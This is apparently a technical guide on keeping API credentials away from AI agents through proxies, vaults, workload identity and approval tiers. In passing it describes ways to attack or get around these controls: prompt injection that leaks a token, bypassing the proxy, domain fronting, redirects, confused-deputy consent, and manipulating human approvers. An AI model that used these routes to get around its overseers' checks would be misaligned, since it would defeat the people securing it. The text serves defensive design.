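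The agent could also have sent the request without an `Authorization` header. Infisical's *Proxied Services* describes a mode in which the proxy adds the header if it is missing and overwrites it if the agent has made one up. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar method, in which the sandbox's variable contains the text `proxy-managed` and the proxy overwrites the whole header. A placeholder like this is useful because some client programs check for a key before they send anything, and Infisical reports that agents often won't attempt a request without a key that looks real.

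### Why an ordinary tunnel can't carry an added credential

A proxy that receives a `CONNECT` request normally connects to GitHub and copies bytes in both directions without reading them. `curl` and GitHub agree on encryption keys during the TLS handshake, and the proxy never has those keys. It knows the host name, the port and the amount of data, but it can't find the `Authorization` header among the encrypted bytes. It can't insert one either, because TLS protects every piece of data with a check that depends on the keys. If the proxy changed a single byte, GitHub would detect the change and close the connection.

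Setting `HTTPS_PROXY` is therefore enough to block forbidden sites but not to add a token, as Anthropic's deployment guide explains. To change the request, the proxy has to decrypt it. The proxy holds one TLS connection with `curl` and another with GitHub, and the request is unencrypted inside the proxy. Engineers call this TLS termination. Attackers use the same technique to spy on traffic, and certificates exist largely to prevent it.

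A computer accepts a website's certificate only if an authority in its trust store has signed it. No reputable public authority would issue a certificate for `api.github.com` to the developer's proxy, so the developer has to create a private authority and add it to the sandbox's trust store.

This gives the private authority a lot of power. An authority in the trust store can normally vouch for any site, including those for which the proxy has no credentials, so whoever holds its private key can impersonate any website to that sandbox. Infisical limits the exposure by using three levels of certificates:

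| Certificate | Where its private key is | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Root, one per organisation | On Infisical's server | Long-term |
| Intermediate, one per proxy | In the proxy's memory | 7 days |
| Site certificate, one per host name | In the proxy's memory | 24 hours |

Someone who stole the intermediate key could impersonate websites to the organisation's agents for up to a week, but couldn't create further certificate authorities. In Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), each sandbox instead gets its own temporary authority, whose key stays in a process beside the sandbox, so a key stolen from one would be useless against the others.

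Installing the authority is also fiddly, because many programs don't use the operating system's trust store. Infisical's start-up command downloads the root certificate and sets six environment variables so that `curl`, Git, Node.js, Deno, Python's Requests library and others trust it. A program rejects the proxy's certificate and reports an error if it reads none of those variables or accepts only a particular certificate for its own service. Cloudflare's sandboxes trust their authority from the start, but its ordinary containers need a command such as `update-ca-certificates` first.

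### Matching and injection

After decrypting a request, the proxy has to choose a credential and decide where to put it. The pseudocode below uses Infisical's matching rules and adds a check of the reply, which Docker performs for some secrets:

```
handle(request, agent):
    dest = the host and port the proxy will connect to
    rules = rules for this agent that match dest and request.path

    if rules is empty:
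        if unmatched_hosts == "block":
            return 403
        return send(request, dest)        # adds no credential

    rule = best(rules)    # exact host before wildcard, then
                          # specific port, then longest path
    secret = vault.get(rule.secret_name)

    if rule.mode == "overwrite":
        request.headers[rule.header] = rule.prefix + secret
    else:
        for part in rule.allowed_parts:   # such as the URL path
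            replace rule.placeholder with secret in part

    reply = send(request, dest)           # does not follow redirects
    return mask(reply, secret)
```

If two rules still tie, Infisical uses the one whose name comes first alphabetically. Its asterisk matches exactly one label, so a rule for `*.github.com` covers `api.github.com` but not `github.com` or `a.b.github.com`. Docker's single asterisk works the same way, but its double asterisk matches any number of labels.

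The products also differ in what they do when no rule matches. By default, Infisical's proxy forwards the request without a credential, because much of what an agent does, such as reading documentation or installing packages, needs none. An operator can configure it to refuse all unmatched hosts instead. If the proxy finds a rule but lacks permission to read the secret, it still forwards the request unchanged, and the service returns a 401 error. The agent sees what looks like a bad token and may search for another.

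OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, is stricter. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, OpenShell's proxy checks separately whether the network policy allows this program to reach this destination and whether the credential belongs there. If only the second check fails, the proxy returns 403 with the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch` and records a security finding. A placeholder that reached the wrong server would do no harm by itself, but an attempt to send one there may be a sign that someone has injected instructions into the agent's context, and a proxy that simply forwards the request would miss it.

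### Four designs

Developers can also keep the token out of the sandbox without a TLS-terminating proxy, mainly by changing the address that a program calls or by giving the agent a tool that makes the call on its behalf. Placeholder substitution concerns where the credential goes in the request, so developers usually combine it with another design.

| | Changed base URL | TLS-terminating proxy | Tool server | Placeholder substitution |
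|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | A plain HTTP request to the proxy | An HTTPS request that the proxy decrypts | A tool name and arguments | A request containing a placeholder |
| New certificate authority | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the request uses HTTPS |
| What it works with | Programs with a configurable address | Most HTTP programs | Services for which someone has written a tool | Services that expect the credential in an unusual place, and programs that insist on a key |
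| Main drawback | One setting per service | Certificates to manage | Development work for each service | The secret can end up in the wrong part of the request |

A developer can route requests through a proxy by changing the **base URL**, the fixed first part of the addresses that a program calls. In the GitHub example, `curl` takes the base URL from the variable `GITHUB_API`. If the developer sets that variable to `http://localhost:8080` and runs a proxy there, `curl` sends the proxy an unencrypted request, so the proxy can add the token before calling GitHub over HTTPS. Anthropic supports this for Claude Code through `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, but only for requests to the model. A Git command or a Python script with GitHub's address built in would ignore both variables.

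Requests to the model suit this design because they all go to one service, and harnesses often let the developer change the address they are sent to. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes such a proxy in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs coding agents in GitHub's automated pipelines. The proxy holds the model provider's key and runs in a separate container from the agent.

The agent can also leave the whole request to a **tool server**, a program outside the sandbox. In the example, the model would call a tool such as `create_issue` with the repository and the title as arguments, and the server would build the request and send it with the token. Anthropic suggests this method for Git, with a tool that passes the agent's commands to a proxy on the host machine. This method doesn't require decrypting the agent's traffic, and the server can leave out dangerous operations. In Agentic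 Workflows, for example, an operator can offer `issue_read` but not `delete_repository`, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*.

GitHub keeps the credentials for these servers in a gateway that runs in its own container and starts the servers. The servers give the agent read-only access to GitHub, and a separate component holds its proposed changes until the run ends. One disadvantage of a tool server is that someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service. It also doesn't help when the agent writes a script that calls an API directly, and such scripts are a large part of a coding agent's work.

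**Placeholder substitution** means the proxy replaces a placeholder in the request with the real credential. Overwriting a header is simpler and covers most APIs, but Telegram, for example, expects a bot's token in the URL path, as in `/bot<token>/sendMessage`. Infisical can replace placeholders in the path, query, headers and body. It skips bodies that are compressed or larger than 10 MiB and doesn't support WebSocket connections, which stay open for messages in both directions. OpenShell can also replace placeholders in WebSocket text messages and Base64-encoded passwords.

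A proxy can leak the real token if it replaces the placeholder in the wrong part of a request. Suppose it replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request to GitHub, and an injected instruction gets the agent to open an issue titled `FAKE-PLACEHOLDER-001`. The proxy would put the real token in the title, and GitHub would publish it. Host binding wouldn't help, because the request goes to the correct host. Infisical therefore makes the operator choose which parts of a request to search, and calls that choice the security boundary. Docker replaces its custom placeholders only in request headers that the user has named or that are on a default list. In any other header, its proxy sends the placeholder unchanged.

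Some services, such as AWS, expect requests signed with a secret key and never receive the key itself, so the proxy has no string to replace. OpenShell's proxy signs these requests again with the real key before forwarding them.

### Keeping the agent away from the vault

The proxy protects a credential only if the agent can't read the proxy's memory, files or environment. In GitHub's ordinary pipelines, every program on the virtual machine can see the same configuration files and environment variables. GitHub says a hijacked agent could find secrets in places such as SSH keys, workflow logs and the `/proc` directory, which exposes details of running programs on Linux. A proxy started in the same environment and under the same user account as the agent would add little protection. Docker runs its proxy on the host machine, outside the sandbox. Infisical recommends a separate machine, and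 Cloudflare runs the proxy on the same machine as the agent but puts the agent in its own virtual machine.

The agent must also not be able to change the files that configure the proxy. Infisical's software reads several settings from a project file, but not the proxy's address, because a malicious change to the project could redirect every agent's traffic. Docker can fetch a token by running a command on the host, such as `gh auth token`. It starts the command in an empty temporary directory and tells users to keep helper programs outside folders that the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could replace the helper with its own code, and Docker would run that code outside the sandbox. The attack on Cline exploited a similar weakness.

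### Programs that ignore the proxy

Programs can ignore `HTTPS_PROXY`, which is only a convention. Anthropic notes that `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and Git follow it, but `fetch()` in Node.js ignores it by default. From Node.js 24, setting `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1` makes `fetch()` follow it. The agent's code can also delete the variable. Infisical acknowledges that its product doesn't force programs to use the proxy.

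A program that bypasses the proxy doesn't get the credential. It sends GitHub the placeholder and receives a 401 error. But the proxy can't log the program's requests or restrict them to allowed hosts, so the program can send the user's files, or any password the user forgot to remove, to any host. The network therefore has to block every route except the one through the proxy.

Anthropic's guide describes a setup in which the agent's container runs with Docker's `--network none` option, which cuts it off from all outside hosts. Its only way out is a Unix socket connected to the proxy. A Unix socket is a special file through which programs on the same machine can exchange data. Programs that expect a network address need a small relay inside the container.

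GitHub uses firewall rules to redirect web traffic to a proxy, even from programs that aren't configured to use one. Before starting the agent, the set-up process drops its permission to change those rules. Cloudflare also intercepts traffic at the network level, but lets the operator change the rules during a session, for example to allow GitHub and npm while the agent installs software and then cut off web access. OpenAI's hosted containers have no outbound network access by default. To enable access, an administrator must list the permitted hosts and the developer must set a network policy in the request.

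A proxy that receives redirected traffic still has to terminate TLS, because it must decrypt a request before it can add a credential. The program therefore still has to trust the proxy's certificate authority.

Traffic other than HTTP needs a different arrangement. Infisical doesn't handle SSH, which many developers use for Git, and suggests using HTTPS with a token instead. Docker can give the sandbox access to an SSH agent, a program on the host that signs login requests without releasing the private key. As with a hardware security module, code in the sandbox can't copy the key but can still request signatures.

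### Tying credentials to destinations

Docker's proxy adds the GitHub token only to requests for six domains, including `api.github.com`, `gist.github.com` and `raw.githubusercontent.com`. It doesn't add the token for `npm.pkg.github.com`, GitHub's package registry, although GitHub would accept a suitable token there. A developer who needs private packages has to add that host separately. RubyDoc.info documents a similar host binding in OpenAI's programming library, an object with a domain, a name and a secret value to inject for that domain.

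The proxy has to check the name of the host that will handle the request. Anthropic warns that its lightweight sandbox trusts the name the client supplies and by default doesn't decrypt the traffic to check it. Code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this through domain fronting, which means naming an allowed site when opening the connection and a different site in the encrypted `Host` header. If the same content delivery network serves both sites, it may pass the request to the second one. A TLS-terminating proxy can compare the two names and refuse the request if they differ.

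Docker's proxy and that of E2B, another sandbox provider, add credentials only to HTTPS requests, so the credentials are encrypted on the way to the service. Infisical also allows plain HTTP for internal services without TLS, and recommends keeping those services inside the same trusted network as the proxy.

A redirect, which is a reply directing the client to repeat its request at another address, can defeat host binding if the proxy follows it without checking the new host. Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically, so a proxy built on one could send the real token to the new address. An attacker who could make an approved service redirect to their server could then collect the token. A proxy should therefore either return redirects to the client or repeat the match before following one. If it returns the redirect to `curl`, any follow-up arrives as a new request and the proxy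 matches it from the beginning, so a host with no rule gets the placeholder at most.

Docker's proxy guards against a related danger from container registries, which store packaged software. When a client requests a private image, the registry can reply with the address of a login server that exchanges the client's password for a token. A hostile registry could give the address of its own server and collect the password. The proxy accepts login addresses on the registry's own host and a few built-in pairings of registry and login server, such as Docker Hub's. For any other login server, the user has to enter the exact host and path. If the user approves `/jwt/auth`, the proxy won't send the password to `/jwt/auth/`.

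### Replies that repeat the secret

A service can expose the credential to the agent by including it in a response. An error page that echoes the request's headers, for example, contains the real token, because the proxy added it before forwarding the request.

When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret, which a user ties to particular hosts, it searches the reply's headers and body for the exact value and for three encoded forms: JSON-escaped, percent-encoded (as in URLs) and Base64. It masks any match before the reply reaches the sandbox. Because the proxy has the secret it just sent, it doesn't have to rely on patterns to recognize it.

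Docker's proxy also blocks some replies that it can't check properly, including partial ones, and returns status 502 instead. HTTP lets a client request a range of bytes from a file, so an agent could otherwise fetch a secret in two halves, neither of which would match the full secret. Blocking these replies may break some legitimate downloads. The filter doesn't check WebSocket messages, and it misses a secret that the service has split across several fields or changed in a way it isn't built to detect. OpenShell's proxy doesn't rewrite replies, so an echoed token would reach the sandbox.

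The filter also can't catch a secret the proxy doesn't already have. This matters most for OAuth logins, whose replies contain new tokens. Docker's proxy normally keeps these tokens and gives the sandbox placeholders. The `passthrough` setting turns this off, so the real tokens enter the sandbox.

### Injection at start-up and injection per request

Vendors use "inject" to mean two different things. Some mean that the platform copies the real credential into the sandbox's environment at start-up, so the agent can read it with `printenv`. Others mean that a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to each request, which keeps the credential away from the agent.

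NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*, last updated in June 2026, says that the OpenShell gateway injects credentials into the sandbox "at provisioning time", when it sets the sandbox up. Another NVIDIA overview lists environment variables such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` and says that OpenShell purges the injected credentials when it deletes the sandbox. Read literally, this means that the real token is in the environment while the agent is running.

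The technical documentation describes a safer design, in which OpenShell sets these variables to placeholders at start-up and the proxy replaces each one with the real credential immediately before forwarding the request. A separate technical page by NVIDIA also describes the variables as placeholders. The overviews may use "credentials" loosely or describe an older version, and the technical pages are the better guide to the current design. All these pages except the separate technical page also describe or support a different route for model requests, which go to a local address, `inference.local`. A router there removes any credential the sandbox supplied and adds the real one.

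The cloud version of Codex uses start-up injection with a time limit. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that secrets are available while a set-up phase installs the project's dependencies, and that the platform removes them before the agent starts. The agent can't read them from the environment, but it also can't use them to open a GitHub issue. This approach suits a key that the project needs only for installing private packages, provided the set-up script doesn't save a copy in a file such as `.npmrc`.

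One sandbox can use both methods. Infisical's start-up command gives the agent the real value of any secret the agent's account can read, which is useful when the agent's code needs the value itself, for example to decrypt a file. If the agent could also read a secret the proxy is supposed to protect, the command will not start unless the developer overrides the check.

Per-request injection also makes it easier to replace a leaked key. With start-up injection, every running sandbox keeps the old key until it restarts. A proxy can switch all of them to the new key at once. Infisical's proxy checks for changes every 60 seconds by default. Docker's proxy can fetch keys from a password manager, but it keeps most of them for 55 minutes unless the user sets a shorter interval. If the developer revokes the old key during that time, the agent's requests may fail until the proxy fetches the new one.

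## How the gateway identifies the agent and obtains the credential

If a proxy added the GitHub token to every request it received, anyone who could reach the proxy could open issues in `acme/shop`. The gateway therefore has to determine which agent is calling, which user the agent is working for, and whether the agent may take the requested action. It also needs a credential to add, and many services issue one only after the user approves access in a browser.

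When the agent opened its issue through the proxy, it identified itself with the string `FAKE-AGENT-SESSION`. Anyone who copies that string can use it, so it is also a bearer token. The proxy improves security only if this string is less useful to a thief than the GitHub token it protects.

### Workload identity

Large companies have long had to identify thousands of running server programs, called workloads, to one another without giving each one a password. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent is another workload and should use the same methods. They advise against static API keys for this because the keys carry no identity and are hard to replace.

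SPIFFE, a widely used set of standards, gives each workload a name that looks like a web address. In CB4A, Hartman includes the user and the session in the name, so an employee called Alice might have an agent named `spiffe://example.com/agent/alice/session-42`. The workload also receives an SVID, a short-lived document that proves the name belongs to it.

The agent gets its SVID from SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, without needing a password. SPIRE examines the machine and then the process requesting the SVID, a check called attestation. It might check where the hosting platform started the process and which software is running. If the results match what an administrator registered, SPIRE issues the SVID. In CB4A, the SVID lasts as long as the agent's session, one hour by default, and the agent has to pass attestation again to get another.

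An SVID can be a certificate with a private key, which the agent uses for mutual TLS. It can also be a signed piece of text called a JWT-SVID, which is a bearer credential and therefore easier to steal. CB4A permits both. If a load balancer decrypts traffic on its way to the gateway, it also ends the mutual TLS connection that identified the agent. Kasselman and colleagues suggest signing individual messages in that case.

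Attestation can identify a program but not the source of its instructions. An agent following a hostile README still passes the same checks. If the model's shell commands run in the same workload as the harness, a script the model has just written may pass them too.

In *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, Sweeney (2026) raises the more practical objection that SPIFFE relies on administrators to set up identities, while agents may start on demand and run only briefly. Sweeney proposes that each agent generate its own key pair. Both documents are drafts, and Sweeney counts several dozen others on agent identity or delegation. The IETF's OAuth group added agents that act for users to its official scope in June 2026, so the details may well change.

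### What a thief can do with a session token

Many products use something simpler than SPIFFE. The gateway issues a session token for one run of the agent, and the agent's software sends it with each request. As with `FAKE-AGENT-SESSION`, a thief who copies the session token can't obtain the GitHub token, but can send requests that the gateway's rules allow until the session ends or someone revokes the session token.

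Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) examines a session token that the company found in April 2026 by running commands inside the sandbox of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. The token, stored in the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable, authenticates the sandbox's outgoing web traffic. It is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for self-contained tokens, and its timestamps are four hours apart.

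Any process in the sandbox can read this token, and so can the model if it prints the environment. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues would forbid the model from reading it, since it requires that the model have no access to the agent's credentials. The token's contents are signed but not encrypted, and include the customer's organisation number, whether the customer is subject to HIPAA (the US law on health data), and every host the sandbox may contact. An attacker could use that list to choose where to send stolen data. Pluto had allowed only `api.github.com`, but the token listed six more hosts, including an error-reporting service and one of Anthropic's test servers. Pluto recommends using a random string instead, which would authenticate the sandbox without revealing this information.

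Pluto also tried using the token from a different container, and the proxy returned status 403. Pluto thinks the proxy checks the token against the container's network address. An outsider who steals this token therefore can't use it from their own machine, although hostile code in the original sandbox still can. Binding the token to a private key would have a similar effect without relying on network addresses. In Sweeney's design, the agent holds a key-bound token that permits particular operations on particular resources, and a server outside the agent's reach uses the real credential.

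MCP now has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls gives the client a handle, such as a workflow number. The client returns the handle as an ordinary tool argument, so it passes through the context window. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from accepting a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each handle under the user ID from the caller's verified token, so that Bob could not use a handle copied from Alice's transcript.

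### Separating the decision from the credential

Once the gateway has identified the agent, it has to decide whether to obtain a credential for it. CB4A assigns this decision to a policy decision point, a program that can't read any credentials. A second program, the credential delivery point, can use the vault but makes no policy decisions and acts only on approvals that the first program has signed.

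The split limits what an attacker gains by taking over one part:

| Part the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's identity, until the SVID expires |
| SPIRE's program on the agent's machine | The ability to submit requests but not approve them |
| Policy decision point | Automatic approvals, but no credentials |
| Credential delivery point | The credentials in use, within the vault's access rules |

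The third row is more serious than it looks because an attacker who controlled both the policy decision point and one agent could approve that agent's requests and receive the resulting tokens. They still couldn't copy the vault or bypass human approval for requests that require it.

The agent asks for access by submitting a signed form that Hartman calls a task request envelope. Hartman's example is an agent that wants to post a weekly summary in a Slack channel:

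| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `envelope_version` | `1.0` | Identifies the format |
| `agent_svid` | A reference to the SVID | Identifies the agent, its user and its session |
| `request_id` | A unique identifier | Distinguishes this request from others |
| `timestamp` | The current time | Records when the agent asked |
| `target.service` | `slack` | Names the outside service |
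| `target.action` | `chat.postMessage` | Names the operation, here posting a message |
| `target.resource` | `#engineering` | Names the channel |
| `target.scope` | `channels:write` | Lists the permissions the agent wants |
| `justification.task_id` | A reference to the user's instruction | Helps investigators trace the request to a task |
| `justification.description` | A short phrase about the weekly summary | Records the agent's stated reason |
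| `ttl_seconds` | `60` | Sets how long the access should last |
| `signature` | A signature over a hash of the envelope | Shows who sent the envelope and that nobody has changed it |

The policy decision point verifies the SVID, compares the target with the administrator's rules, and checks whether the request is normal for this agent. It may approve a narrower scope than the agent requested. The administrator chooses how specific the rules are, from "may write to Slack" to "may write only to `#engineering`".

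Slack's permissions cover types of action, not individual channels, so a Slack token could not enforce the channel rule. (The permission for posting is `chat:write`, not the one in Hartman's example.) CB4A's fallback, the proxy, could enforce it by checking the channel before adding the real Slack token to the request. The agent would hold a 60-second token for the proxy.

### Why the agent's reason does not count

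Hartman forbids the policy decision point from considering the justification text. The agent writes that text, and an agent under an attacker's control will write whatever is most likely to win approval. If a language model assessed the text, it could also contain a prompt injection aimed at that model. The text is for people who investigate incidents.

CB4A sends some requests to a person for approval and shows that person the agent's justification. A persuasive lie in the justification can influence the approver, even though it can't affect the software. Hartman is therefore too optimistic in concluding that no risk remains from this source if developers follow the specification. Showing the user's original instruction would be safer, provided the broker gets it from the harness's records and not from the agent.

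CB4A has three approval tiers:

| Tier | Requests | How approval works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorised in advance and normal for this agent | The policy decision point approves them in under 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderately risky or unusual for this agent | A person receives a notification, and the broker refuses the request after five minutes without an answer |
| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves with a security key or similar device while the agent waits |

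A new agent's first Slack summary might go to Tier 2, and later ones to Tier 1 once posting has become normal. The broker should send Tier 2 and 3 requests to the team responsible for the agent, since that team knows what the agent is for. If the approval service fails, the broker continues to process Tier 1 requests and refuses all others.

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Hartman suggests limiting how many requests an agent can make, requiring a pause after a run of approvals, and occasionally making a harmless request look suspicious to see whether the approver notices. Hartman concedes that these measures only reduce the problem.

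A harness may also ask the user to confirm an action, as Claude Code does before most shell commands. Kasselman and colleagues say that this confirmation is not authorization by itself, because the final decision belongs to the authorization server. They recommend that the agent turn the confirmation into a request to that server, which can then ask the user directly, for example through a phone app. The existing standard for this, CIBA, does not fit well when a task needs approval partway through.

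### Company login, then browser consent

The gateway may approve a request but have no token for it. Posta describes how the commercial version of agentgateway obtains one in two stages.

In the first stage, the agent's client, such as Claude Code, connects to the gateway. The client registers itself and sends Alice to her company's login page. After she logs in, the client receives a signed token that identifies her. It includes this token in every tool call, so the gateway can identify her before any tool runs.

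The second stage takes place the first time the agent needs a particular outside service:

1. The agent calls a GitHub tool.
2. The gateway looks for a GitHub token under Alice's name. It finds none, so it refuses the call and returns a web address.
3. Alice opens the address and approves access on GitHub's own page.
4. GitHub issues an access token and a refresh token to the gateway's token service, which stores them under Alice's identity and the name of the resource.
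5. The agent repeats the call, and the gateway adds Alice's access token.

Later calls skip the middle steps. The web address may enter the context window, but neither GitHub token does. Because tokens are stored by user, Alice doesn't have to approve access again next week, and Bob's agent can't receive her token by mistake. But any agent Alice starts can also use her GitHub access, even for an unrelated task, unless a policy prevents it.

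Consent screens can fail if the gateway uses the same client ID with the outside service for every agent. *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this. Alice approves the gateway once, and the service stores a cookie in her browser to record her approval. An attacker then registers their own client with the gateway and sends Alice a link that starts a login for that client. Her browser still has the cookie, so the service skips the consent screen. The gateway sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that works at the gateway.

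The attacker never gets Alice's token for the outside service, but can now use that service as Alice through the gateway. This is a confused deputy attack, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its authority. The Model Context Protocol requires such a gateway to show its own consent page for every new client before contacting the outside service. The page must name the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the reply.

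### Why a server may not forward the client's token

Alice's client sends the gateway a token that identifies her. If the gateway forwarded that token to GitHub, GitHub would reject it because GitHub didn't issue it. Inside a company, though, several services may accept tokens from the same login system, so forwarding would often work.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the specification's July revision, prohibits an MCP server from passing a client's token on to another service. The server must accept only tokens issued for it, and if it calls another service, it needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. The client must name the intended server in a `resource` parameter whenever it requests a token, even if the authorization server doesn't support the parameter.

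Model Context Protocol gives several reasons for the ban:

- The second service may rely on the token's audience for rate limits and monitoring, which a forwarded token can bypass.
- The second service's logs may attribute a request to the wrong caller, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- A thief with a stolen token could use a server that doesn't check tokens as a route for taking data.
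- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

These rules don't cover every case. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a local server that reads a GitHub key from an environment variable, as many do, does not break the rule by sending that key to GitHub.

Posta's own diagram is harder to reconcile with the ban. In it, the gateway adds the GitHub token to a request for an MCP server, which then calls GitHub. If the server reuses that token for the call, it appears to be doing what the specification forbids. There is no conflict if the token was meant for the MCP server, as it could be when GitHub runs that server. Otherwise, the gateway would have to add the token to the request that goes from the MCP server to GitHub.

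### ID-JAG and company policy

An employee who uses ten services through an agent may have to click through ten consent screens. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, replaces those screens with a decision by the employer:

1. Alice logs in to her company's identity provider, the system that manages its employees' accounts.
2. Her agent's client asks the identity provider for access to a particular MCP server.
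3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, which may depend on Alice's team or role, and issues a signed statement (the ID-JAG).
4. The client presents the statement to the MCP server's authorization server, which issues an access token.

MCP includes this procedure in an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Okta was the first identity provider to support it, according to the Model Context Protocol project. Claude and Visual Studio Code were the first clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase ran the first servers. The extension saves clicks, gives the company one record of who has access to what, and makes it harder for an employee to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

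However, the employee no longer chooses which services to connect. When an administrator enables a server for a whole team, it becomes available to every member's agent, even if the agent's task doesn't require it.

Posta notes that ID-JAG works only if the identity provider and the outside service both support it, and GitHub does not accept these statements from a company's Okta account. Even when both do, the exchange produces an access token that the gateway or client has to store, or else repeat the exchange for every call. Posta concludes that ID-JAG changes who approves access but not where the credential ends up.

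The conclusion is right, but the token store can be less dangerous if the gateway can request new tokens under company policy. It could then keep only short-lived access tokens and delete them freely. If users grant access through a browser consent screen instead, the gateway has to keep refresh tokens or send users back to that screen whenever an access token expires.

### The vault in Anthropic's Managed Agents

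Anthropic moved credentials out of the agent's container in Managed Agents partly because someone who stole them could have started new sessions without the original restrictions. Its engineers considered narrower tokens, but these rely on guesses about what Claude can't do with limited access, and those guesses become outdated as models improve.

The developer stores credentials for MCP servers in a vault and names that vault when creating a session. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the request goes to a proxy along with a token for the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential and calls the outside service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential. The vault accepts fixed tokens and OAuth tokens, and Anthropic renews the OAuth tokens. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the renewal address can't change after the developer creates the credential,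 which prevents anyone from redirecting the refresh token later.

Anthropic also lets developers use vault credentials through environment variables, for command-line programs and direct API calls. OpenAI has a similar vault, which uses placeholders and host binding for requests from its sandboxes.

The vault keeps credentials away from the agent but doesn't stop one user from using another's. hi120ki notes in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that everyone with API access to a workspace can use every vault in it. Bob can start a session with Alice's vault and have the agent read and edit her Notion pages. Agentgateway avoids this by looking up the token using the logged-in user's identity. For Managed Agents, hi120ki wrote a separate interface that identifies each user and selects only that user's vault. The interface helps only if ordinary users have no direct access to Anthropic's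 console or API. The vault also can't narrow a token's scope, so the developer has to do that when requesting the token.

Anthropic's April design handles Git differently. Anthropic uses a repository's access token to clone the repository before the agent starts, then "wire[s] it into the local git remote", the setting for where Git pushes changes. If the token were part of the remote's address, as it is in many home-made set-ups, any code in the sandbox could read it, and running `git remote -v` would print it into the context window. hi120ki describes the token as embedded in the local remote but also concludes that code in the sandbox can't access any credentials. In an ordinary Git configuration, these can't both be true.

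According to *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be Anthropic's own, the token never enters the container. Git commands, and GitHub API calls for the attached repository, go through a proxy on Anthropic's side that adds the token after the request leaves the sandbox. The local Git remote would then point to that proxy and contain no secret. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* confirms that the service uses the token to clone and push and that the developer can replace it during a session, but doesn't specify where the token is kept.

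The agent therefore probably can't read the Git token, though this conclusion rests on documentation rather than an outside test. A developer can check by attaching a repository with a disposable token and searching the sandbox for that exact string, starting with `.git/config` and the environment variables.

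## What an agent can still do when it holds no secret

On 27 September 2026, researchers at Corvic AI tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, from inside an agent's sandbox. An agent that uses this product names a connector (a stored record of one outside service), and the vault adds the credential to the request on its way out. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe four properties that the vault should have:

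1. Code in the sandbox can't read the credential in its environment, in its own requests or in the usual files.
2. The vault attaches the credential only to requests for the connector's configured host.
3. The sandbox has no cloud identity that could replace the credential. (Programs on a cloud machine can often fetch a token from a special metadata address.)
4. Administrators manage the status and permissions of all connectors centrally, and the sandbox sees those details but no secrets.

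Two experiments each used one connector. The first used FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The code searched its environment variables and 12 common credential files, tried the metadata addresses of AWS and Google Cloud, and called three echo services, which send back whatever they receive. The second used GitHub and repeated some of these checks.

As a positive control, an authenticated request to the connector's own host had to succeed. Without it, a sandbox with no network access would have passed every test for leaks. As negative controls, the echo services had to receive no `Authorization` header, and OpenAI's API, an unrelated service, had to report that authentication was missing.

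All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub recognised the account even though the code supplied no credential, and neither the echo services nor OpenAI received a credential.

The FRED connector didn't work, however. FRED expects its key in the URL query, but the connector was set up to put it in the `Authorization` header, so FRED returned status 400. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure that leaked nothing. The failure also weakens the first experiment because, without a successful FRED request, there is no proof that the vault was attaching the key to requests at all. The key's absence from the echo replies therefore means little. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because it combined a successful request with clean echo replies. None of the 16 probes tested central management.

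Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, token capture during an OAuth refresh, or a compromised destination, which would receive the real credential with every request. They also left out DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a domain name after a program has checked it.

### What the vault does not fix

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, for a maximum of 25. The scores are judgments by people who work for the vault's maker, not measurements.

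| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with excessive privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

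The score for excessive privilege falls only from 20 to 15 because the vault doesn't change what a token permits. The score for indirect injection falls from 25 to 12, which may overstate the vault's benefit. On these scales, 12 can only be 3 × 4, so likelihood and impact must both have dropped from 5. A vault can reduce the impact by keeping the credential out of reach, but it doesn't make a model less likely to follow hostile text.

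A manipulated agent can still ask the proxy to do anything the credential allows. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* argues that a broker reduces the worst case from credential theft to attempted misuse, which scope and policy can catch. That is true only if someone has set a scope or written a policy that catches the misuse.

### The confused deputy

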